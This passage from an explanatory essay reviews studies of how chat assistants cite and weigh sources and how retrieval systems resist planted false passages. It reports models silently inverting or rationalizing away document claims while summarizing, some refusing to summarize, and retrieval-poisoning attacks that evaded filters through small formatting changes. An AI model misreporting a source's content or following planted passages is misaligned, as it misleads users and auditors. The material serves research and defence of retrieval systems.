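In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) checked the credibility of the sites that four assistants cited. They chose 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They put each claim to the assistants both as someone checking it and as someone who already believed it. They then looked up the cited sites, mainly in Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, and left unrated sites out of the credibility figures.

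| Assistant | Credible citations | Low-credibility citations | Citations per chat | Chats citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |

The remaining rated citations fell in between. GPT-5's rate was only 2% per citation, but it cited about 20 sources per chat, so 15% of its chats included a disinformation site. Posing as a believer made little difference to any of the assistants.

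*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) produced nearly the opposite ranking. It collected 3,996 sources from 12 systems answering 100 questions. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures, including factual accuracy, neutrality, the author's accountability and how cluttered the page was. GPT-5 came first with a weighted score of 89 out of 100, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro came tenth with 79.

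The two studies differ enough to explain this. Vykopal and colleagues rated whole sites and asked only about disputed claims, while Jin and colleagues rated individual pages and included shopping questions. Results also depend on the product version. In the KInIT study, 86% of GPT-5's citations were credible in thinking mode, about the same share as Perplexity's, but only 70% were credible without it. Neither ranking reliably shows which assistant judges sources best.

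SourceBench's evaluator is also a weak point, because the researchers calibrated it on only 45 pages graded by two students. One author is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 probably screens its sources for authority. Their main data can't establish this, because they excluded pages that a model visited but didn't cite. GPT-5 may have rejected many bad pages, or its search tool may have returned few of them.

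The researchers came closer to an answer by changing one component at a time. They gave two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, one with reasoning and one without, the same two search tools, GenseeAI's and the lower-scoring Tavily. Switching from Tavily to GenseeAI's tool raised the source score by about six points for the version without reasoning but lowered it by about two for the reasoning version. In one shopping query, Tavily returned pages covering only part of what the shopper wanted, and the reasoning model identified the gap and searched again. Citation quality therefore depends on both the model and the search tool, and an auditor can't separate their effects by counting citations from a finished product.

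Good citations don't guarantee a good answer. On questions from HotpotQA, GPT-4o gave the fewest correct answers of the nine systems compared, although its sources ranked fourth of 12 overall. The marking required an exact match, so GPT-4o may have lost points for its wording.

Conversely, a model can cite a bad source without accepting its claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) compared chatbots with search engines. The chatbots failed less often, although they cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates. The comparison is rough because a chatbot failed if it repeated a falsehood or didn't challenge it, while a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page offered false information. Still, the result gives auditors good reason not to assume that a model accepts the claims of a source it cites.

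### Partisan sites without a label

A citation helps a reader only if the reader can tell who is behind the cited site. On 25 September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in Politico of how seven chatbots answered election questions connected with 12 partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six on each side. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

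The rate was highest for ChatGPT, at 70.8%, followed by Copilot and Perplexity (54.2% each), Claude (50%), Gemini (41.7%), Meta AI (37.5%) and Grok (29.2%). With 24 answers per chatbot, one answer changes a rate by about four points, so the order of the chatbots in the middle is weak evidence of real differences between them. NewsGuard chose prompts connected with these sites, so the overall rate of 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general.

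The missing label is the more serious finding. The Alaska Independent, which registered its website on 30 May 2026, belongs to a progressive network. It has no connection with the Juneau Independent, a local news outlet that reported on it. A voter who saw the Alaska Independent cited would have no reason to suspect its affiliation. In 7.7% of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

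The audit doesn't show how much the sites influenced the answers. A chatbot might cite one for a candidate's age and ignore its praise of the candidate.

NewsGuard sells a product meant to address the problem it measured. In May, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would show its ratings beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. The Russian state news agency TASS, for example, appears with a score of 15 out of 100. Subscribers can inspect these scores, but the extension adds them after the chatbot has written its answer, so subscribers still can't see whether the model gave TASS any weight.

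NewsGuard's commercial interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat its counts, though it doesn't make them wrong. Repeating them would be difficult. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that anyone who reruns one of its audits weeks or months later will probably get different outputs, because the chatbots and the available reporting keep changing. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes an example from tests by *The Washington Post*, in which Claude first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits but in the second round often linked to the Ballot Brief, an AI-built site that one man controls.

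### When a model misreports its source

If a model's written reasons were reliable, they would be more informative than citations. Models in the workplace-thread experiment sometimes questioned a statistic and then endorsed the analyst who had supplied it. A model can also reject a document's claims without saying so.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) measured this. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents, with each document presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large research project. The documents in a pair differed only in their claims, one that models agree with and one that they disagree with. In one pair, the first document concluded that infants should sleep on their backs and the second that they should sleep on their stomachs. Other pairs covered prejudice, mathematics and politics. The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight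 families to summarize each document in one sentence.

A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, even if it added a separate note of disagreement. Unfaithful summaries weakened the claim, labelled it false, added a correction, treated the document as fiction or refused the task. The worst kind, silent inversion, attributed the opposite conclusion to the document without warning.

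faithfulness gap = % faithful when the model agrees − % faithful when it disagrees

Since only the claim differed, the gap measures how much the model's own opinion affected its report. When simply asked for a summary, every model had a gap, from 3.8 points for an early version of Tulu 3 8B to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet faithfully reported about 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of the others. The gap also grew with model size, from 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.1 for the 70B version.

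The researchers then asked the models to reason before summarizing and had another model classify the reasoning. The table covers the documents the models disagreed with.

| What the reasoning did | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated the claim neutrally and reported it | 17.6% | 74.3% | 81.3% |
| Called the claim false and announced a correction | 11.8% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
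| Argued that the document was untrustworthy to justify not reporting it (rationalized override) | 65.1% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| Never mentioned changing the claim (silent override) | 3.2% | 13.4% | 7.8% |
| Declared the document fictional or hypothetical | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Solved the problem itself and reported its own answer | 1.4% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Promised a faithful report, then changed the claim | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

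Zahraei and colleagues consider the rationalized override especially dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible while the model abandons its task. But the silent override is worse for an auditor who wants to know whether the model distrusted a document. Sonnet's reasoning usually showed its distrust, while GPT-4o's showed none in about half of the cases where it didn't simply report the claim.

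Sonnet also discounted the wrong documents. When it reasoned first, it faithfully reported only 42.4% of the documents it agreed with and 10.3% of the others, often treating them as parodies or thought experiments.

Training can make overrides harder to see. Tulu 3 70B silently inverted 6.2% of the unsafe or prejudiced claims after its first stage of further training, and 46.9% after the next stage, which taught it to prefer some answers to others. Sonnet silently inverted only 1.3% of such claims but refused to summarize 46.6% of the documents, which a reader would at least notice.

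The claims in these documents were unusually firm. When the researchers gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation, they found only two silent inversions in 4,592 responses. The models mostly weakened the claims instead. Silent inversion is therefore probably rare with ordinary web text, though weakening a claim still misleads readers about what the author wrote.

A chatbot answering a parent's question should reject a document that recommends putting infants to sleep on their stomachs. But if it says the document recommends putting them on their backs, the parent gets good advice while anyone auditing the answer would conclude that the system had retrieved a sound source. The study used single documents, so it doesn't show how often this happens when a model combines several.

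Telling a model to report only what a document states is an unreliable fix. It helped most of the 15 models tested but made five less faithful. Without the instruction, Gemma-3 12B often reported a prejudiced claim and added a separate note that the claim was wrong, so readers could see both the source's claim and the model's assessment of it. The instruction banned such notes.

### Removing a passage and asking again

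Zahraei and colleagues could detect silent overrides because they had two versions of each document and knew exactly what differed. An auditor can test a real answer in a similar way by removing a passage or changing its stated source, then running the model again.

Suppose the auditor reruns the pump question 20 times with each of these inputs:

| Pages given to the model | Runs that answer 9 bar |
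|---|---|
| Both dealers and the magazine | 18 of 20 |
| First dealer removed | 17 of 20 |
| Second dealer removed | 16 of 20 |
| Both dealers removed | 1 of 20 |
| Both dealers kept, but labelled as anonymous posts | 10 of 20 |

The fourth row shows that the dealers' pages produced the wrong answer. The last row shows that the dealers' names also mattered, because the model gave the same text less weight when it seemed to come from strangers.

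A removal test gives stronger evidence than a model's stated reason. When a model writes that it relied on a particular source, that statement is also model output, and it isn't guaranteed to match what determined the answer. In a removal test, the auditor runs the model with and without a passage, and so controls the difference between the two sets of runs. If the answer changes by more than chance would explain, the removed passage was responsible.

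Removing either dealer alone changed almost nothing, so an auditor who stopped there would have cleared both. Testing every combination of ten passages would take 1,024 sets of runs, so in practice auditors have to group pages that make the same claim. Removing a page also shortens the input and moves later pages up, but replacing it with an irrelevant page of similar length can prevent this. With a search agent, the auditor also has to keep the search results the same, because the missing page may otherwise lead the agent to run different searches.

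Detecting a small effect takes many runs. If a model gives a particular answer in 12 of 20 runs with a passage and 9 of 20 without it, the difference is 15 percentage points, but the standard error is about 16, so the difference could easily be chance. About 200 runs of each kind would reduce the standard error to 5 points. A single rerun of a chatbot's answer is very weak evidence, which is why some audits repeat their prompts. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* when testing chatbots on Kremlin disinformation.

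A removal test measures how much a passage influenced the answer, but not whether that influence was justified. It can also miss discounting, because if removing a page makes no difference, the model may have distrusted the page or had the same fact from elsewhere. Changing the source's name while keeping the text is the better test of whether the model takes the source into account.

Outsiders can seldom run either test properly. A developer using Anthropic's search tool can block one site and repeat a question, but the search may return a new page in its place, so two things change. The result also may not apply to the consumer app. Vykopal and colleagues collected their answers through the assistants' websites because the websites may filter disinformation more strictly than the developer versions.

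Even the company running a system can be unable to repeat a test if it doesn't record which model answered. Zahraei and colleagues queried Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek in May 2026 under general names that don't identify a fixed version, and they acknowledge that they didn't log the version dates. The repair firm would need to save the exact prompt, the passages in order, the settings and the model version, and it still couldn't rerun the test if the supplier later withdrew the model.

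### Easy to inspect and still wrong

The repair firm's filter wrongly excluded the inspector because nobody had rated the site, and it kept a complete record of the exclusion. Anyone can verify that the software followed the list, but this doesn't show that the list was right, and people may disagree about who should decide what goes on it.

An unexplained judgment can also be right. Claude reportedly didn't repeat Germain's hot-dog ranking, and nobody outside Anthropic knows why. That answer was still better, for someone who only wanted the truth about competitive eating, than a wrong answer with a thorough record of how it was produced.

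A record makes mistakes easier to find and correct. Once the firm rates the inspector's site, the filter will no longer drop it for any question, and the old records show which answers to check. If the model had read the inspector's report but given more weight to the dealers, the firm could rewrite its instructions or change models, but it would have to test again to learn whether the problem was fixed or now affected other questions.

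Publishing the whole record would also help attackers, because Kumar and Sahaym's attacker beat their detector just by learning which passages had passed. A firm could show users which pages it dropped and give the scores and thresholds only to an auditor, but an attacker could still learn from the list of dropped pages which attempts had failed.

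## Using filters and model judgment together

Most systems, including the repair firm's, can use both a filter and a careful model, so that a false passage has to get past each in turn. How much protection the model adds depends on which passages the filter misses.

Suppose the filter misses 10% of bad passages, and the model repeats the claims in 30% of the bad passages it reads. If the two fail independently, 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of bad passages reach an answer. But the passages that pass the filter may be the most persuasive ones, because a writer who makes a page look ordinary to software will often make it convincing to a model too. If the model repeats the claims in 80% of those passages, 8% of bad passages reach an answer. That is still far below the 30% that would get through without the filter, but the model adds little because it stops only a fifth of what the filter misses.

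A repeat rate of 80% is realistic. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested four models that did well on research tasks until one misleading document was added to their search results. They then switched to the document's false value on 73% to 98% of the tasks they had previously solved. GPT-5.4's searches still returned the true value in all 100 tasks, but the model searched less, 4.5 times per task instead of 7.1.

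The 30% figure also doesn't show differences between questions. In the hint experiments by Guo and colleagues, a friend's opinion and a dog's opinion moved a small model most on largely the same questions, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89. An attacker who finds such questions may face almost no resistance from the model.

If the filter and the model err independently, the share of bad passages that both miss is the product of their miss rates, but the share of sound passages lost is nearly the sum of their false-rejection rates. For example, if the filter removes 5% of sound passages and the model wrongly dismisses 10% of the rest, the system loses 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5% of them.

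In the earlier example of 1,000 passages with 10 bad ones, the model alone would repeat three false claims. Adding the filter cuts this to 0.3 if the filter and the model fail independently, and to 0.8 if their failures are correlated. The filter also removes about 50 sound passages, or 18 to 23 for each false claim prevented. If the model repeated only 1% of bad passages, the filter would remove at least 500 sound passages for each false claim prevented. A filter therefore helps a strong model less, much as a restricted search helped the stronger models less in the neurology test.

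A second layer can let more false claims through, although this arithmetic rules that out. When the filter removes sound passages, the model has less evidence against the false claims. He points out that researchers nearly always test defences one at a time, so they tend to assume that combining them helps. The few studies that test combinations have mixed results.

### Three layers and one weakness

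The *TriShieldRAG* experiments are the clearest example of correlated failure. The system screens each document's text on entry, then scores the retrieved documents for trust, partly by how well they agree with one another. Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 then vote on the answer. If the models disagree, the software drops the least trusted documents and queries the models again.

The researchers planted five passages for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2.7 million passages. The three layers together lowered the attack success rate from 79% to 1%, but the entry screen accounted for the entire reduction, by detecting one feature that this attack's text always had. After a small change in formatting, the screen missed all 500 planted passages. The attack then succeeded on 62% of questions with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, it succeeded on 85% with the defence and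 86% without it.

The researchers also controlled how many of the five retrieved passages were false, with the entry screen out of action.

| Planted passages out of five | Attack success rate | Average agreement among the models | Questions where the retry dropped a sound passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
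| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The three models agreed most when they were almost always wrong. Since all three were given the same passages, their agreement mainly measures how consistent those passages are. The trust score has the same weakness, because planted passages written for one question resemble one another. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out the contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

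The researchers attribute the extra six points of attack success to the retry, which they argue discards the remaining sound passage. The last column doesn't support this well, since the retry discarded sound passages mostly when there was no attack. The extra harm also didn't appear on HotpotQA. A safer conclusion is that the trust score and the vote added no protection once the screen had failed, even though every planted document carried a label that lowered its trust score. No real attacker would supply such a label.

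These results cover one search model and one panel, and the attacker made only very mild changes. Reading each passage separately would address the shared weakness more directly than adding a model from a fourth company.

### A check that left nothing for the retriever to stop

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, measured two layers separately. Their system shares a name with Cheng and colleagues' filter but works differently.

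They first hardened the retriever, the model that matches passages to questions, against false documents. They had a language model rewrite sound documents to include invented facts, reversed facts or bad reasoning, then trained the retriever to give each original a similarity score at least 0.2 higher than the false version's.

The other layer is a check at the time of answering. The model answers once from all five retrieved passages and then five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. Each passage gets a score:

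score = (1 − similarity of the two answers) + 0.5 × fall in the model's uncertainty

The last term counts only if uncertainty falls. If leaving out one passage produces a quite different answer, with a similarity of 0.4, and lowers the model's uncertainty by 0.6, that passage scores 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. A passage whose removal hardly changes the answer might score 0.05. The system removes the highest-scoring passage before writing the final answer. This automates the auditor's removal test, using the model's behaviour rather than its explicit judgment of each passage.

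The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, with 10% of the documents poisoned.

| Defence | Right document in the top five | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 10.1% |
| Hardened retriever | 31.9% | 7.2% |
| Answer-time check | 25.9% | 0% |
| Both | 31.4% | 0% |

The check removed all the measured attacks by itself, so the hardened retriever contributed only by ranking documents better. It found the right document more often, which helps even when nobody is attacking. But it was an unreliable defence. With 5% of documents poisoned, attacks succeeded more often with the hardened retriever (9.1%) than with the ordinary one (6.1%).

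The zeros are limited evidence because the attack was weak to begin with and some conditions had as few as 33 questions. No successes in 33 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. Kumar and colleagues ran each condition only once and didn't test PoisonedRAG or any attack optimized against the retriever.

They also didn't test several planted passages at once, which is the most serious gap. If two passages make the same false claim, leaving out either one changes little, as with the two dealers' pages about the pump. The researchers acknowledge that their check can't detect this. The hardened retriever might help here, because pushing one of the two passages out of the top five would let the check detect the other. Their experiment can't show whether a second layer would help, because one layer already stops everything.

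The check also has drawbacks. It needs six model calls instead of one, and it can remove a sound passage that is the only one containing a distinctive fact. When 30% of documents were poisoned, it lowered the hardened retriever's rate of finding the right document from 31.8% to 27.4%.

### A model check that worked only with help

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, tested every combination of three layers on 50 retrieved passages, usually including five planted ones:

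- The cluster filter compares the passages using a different embedding model from the retriever's, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest.
- The wording filter removes passages whose opening words nearly repeat the question.
- The model check has a language model answer from memory, then judge each passage separately. It removes a passage only if the passage clearly contradicts that answer and shows no sign of being a genuine update. If the model is unsure, the passage stays.

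The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model. In the simple attack, planted passages repeat the question. In the stronger attack, the attacker uses the retriever's internal workings to optimize the passages.

| Layers | Simple attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 74% |
| Cluster filter | 33% | 57% |
| Wording filter | 4% | 71% |
| Model check | 68% | 71% |
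| Cluster and wording filters | 3% | 53% |
| Cluster filter and model check | 11% | 28% |
| Wording filter and model check | 3% | 68% |
| All three | 9% | 28% |

Against the stronger attack, the model check alone lowered the success rate by only three points. The rate was 57% with the cluster filter alone and 28% with both. If the check had cut the 57% by the same proportion as it did on its own, the rate would have been about 55%.

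The number of planted passages probably explains this. In another test, with no defence, the attack succeeded on none of the questions with one planted passage, 47% with two and 66% with five. Removing two or three of the five passages therefore helps little, but two layers that together remove four help a great deal. When layers remove different passages, combining them can work better than the independent calculation predicts.

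Adding the model check to both filters raised the simple attack's success rate from 3% to 9%, and from 12% to 31% on HotpotQA. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to the check discarding sound passages that didn't match the model's memory. The filters had already removed most of the planted text, so there was little left for the check to catch.

When the researchers reworded the planted passages so that they no longer repeated the question, the wording filter removed almost nothing, and attacks got past the two filters on 32% of the questions in Natural Questions. Adding the model check cut this to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%. On HotpotQA, the check reduced the average number of remaining planted passages from 2.55 to 1.22 and raised accuracy from 34% to 45%.

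Protection still depended on what the model knew. The check abstained on all ten questions about events after the model's training. It did no harm, and the two filters removed all the planted passages, but the check would have added no protection if the filters had failed. In another case, a planted passage imitated a genuine Wikipedia article and changed only the answer. It passed all three layers because the false answer was plausible.

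The study used 100 questions per dataset and did not test attackers who know which embedding model the cluster filter uses or what the thresholds are. The defence also needs many passages to sort. When only five were retrieved, attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time.

There is a stronger reason to combine a filter with isolated answering, because voting works only while few of the passages are bad. The filter needs to remove only enough bad passages for the sound answers to win the vote. Choudhary and colleagues used their attention filter to remove suspicious passages and then applied RobustRAG's keyword method to the rest. Attack success averaged 1.22%, lower than with either defence alone.

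### Telling the model that its sources are vetted

A filter could also make the model less careful. Suppose telling the model that someone has vetted all the sources raises its repeat rate from 30% to 60%. The combined failure rate in the independent case then doubles, from 3% to 6%, even though the filter works as well as before.

The nearest evidence comes from *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026). Kumar and Chopra gave eight models trivia questions with a note that "the verified source" supported a particular wrong answer. Seven of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, got wrong 45% to 88% of the questions they had answered correctly without the note. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave no more wrong answers with the note than without it. In all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion of the same answer had the least effect and the "verified" wording had the most, so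 the claim of authority matters, not just the extra text.

The note endorsed one answer, so this is not quite the same risk. A general statement that all sources are vetted might have a smaller effect. A better test would give a model the same planted passages with and without that statement.

For now, the prompt should describe what the software checked, such as "the publisher's signature is valid", instead of calling a source verified. The software should also keep its labels separate from the retrieved passages, since anyone can write "verified" on a web page.

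Kumar and Chopra reduced the effect in four of the five open-weight models by removing a pattern of internal activity associated with endorsement. In Qwen3.5, agreement with the wrong source fell from 42.7% to 5.2%. They did not test whether the model still accepted correct sources, and a model that ignored every source would show the same improvement.

Telling the model to be suspicious doesn't work reliably either. *The SMeL Test* (2025) reports that models relied on the worst sources even when told to ignore them, although they could say which sources were better. This gap was smaller in reasoning models and sometimes absent. Pradhan and Goley's critical prompts usually reduced trust in valid evidence somewhat too.

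### Dividing the work

Fast, explicit rules should usually run before model judgment. The two TRIS filters took about 12 milliseconds per question, while checking every passage with a model added 16 to 19 seconds in live searches. A rule's decisions are also easier to reproduce, and any planted passages it removes can't influence the model's answer.

For questions about its own pumps, the repair firm can check the manufacturer's signature and use the manual. For a rival's pump, it can exclude known scam sites, merge pages that copy one another and limit how many of the remaining passages come from one site. These rules don't require deciding whether 6 bar or 9 bar is right. The model is better used for that decision, because it can detect that one page describes an older version of the pump or that two sources measured different things. A rule that removed every page in the minority would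 discard evidence needed to resolve the conflict.

The filter's strictness should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. With correlated failures, the filter in the earlier example prevents 2.2 false claims per 1,000 passages and removes about 50 sound passages. If one in 50 of those removals makes the system miss a right answer, it misses one right answer to avoid 2.2 false claims, which is worthwhile. If one in five does, the system misses ten, and the filter is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a missing answer. A false claim about a safety valve's pressure easily does that much harm, but one about which pump is quieter probably doesn't.

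The firm could therefore require two independent sources for a pressure and send unresolved conflicts to an engineer, but let the model answer the question about noise from whatever it finds. It could fully isolate the answering model, as Yu and colleagues propose, only for dangerous questions or unfamiliar sites.

TRIS can save time by running its model check only when its two filters disagree, which happened on 21% of HotpotQA questions. But a planted passage that satisfies both filters causes no disagreement, so the system may never check the most convincing fakes. When a wrong answer could be dangerous, the model check should run every time.

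The firm also has to test the layers together, because one can break another. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), researchers stacked four defences for an AI agent's memory, and the reranker lost access to the stored memories and failed on every question. They noticed because the software crashed, but without a crash the failure could have been mistaken for a genuine result.

The firm needs the 80% figure, and it can get it only by finding test passages that its filter misses and counting how often the model repeats them. Testing the model on planted passages in general would give the 30% figure instead.
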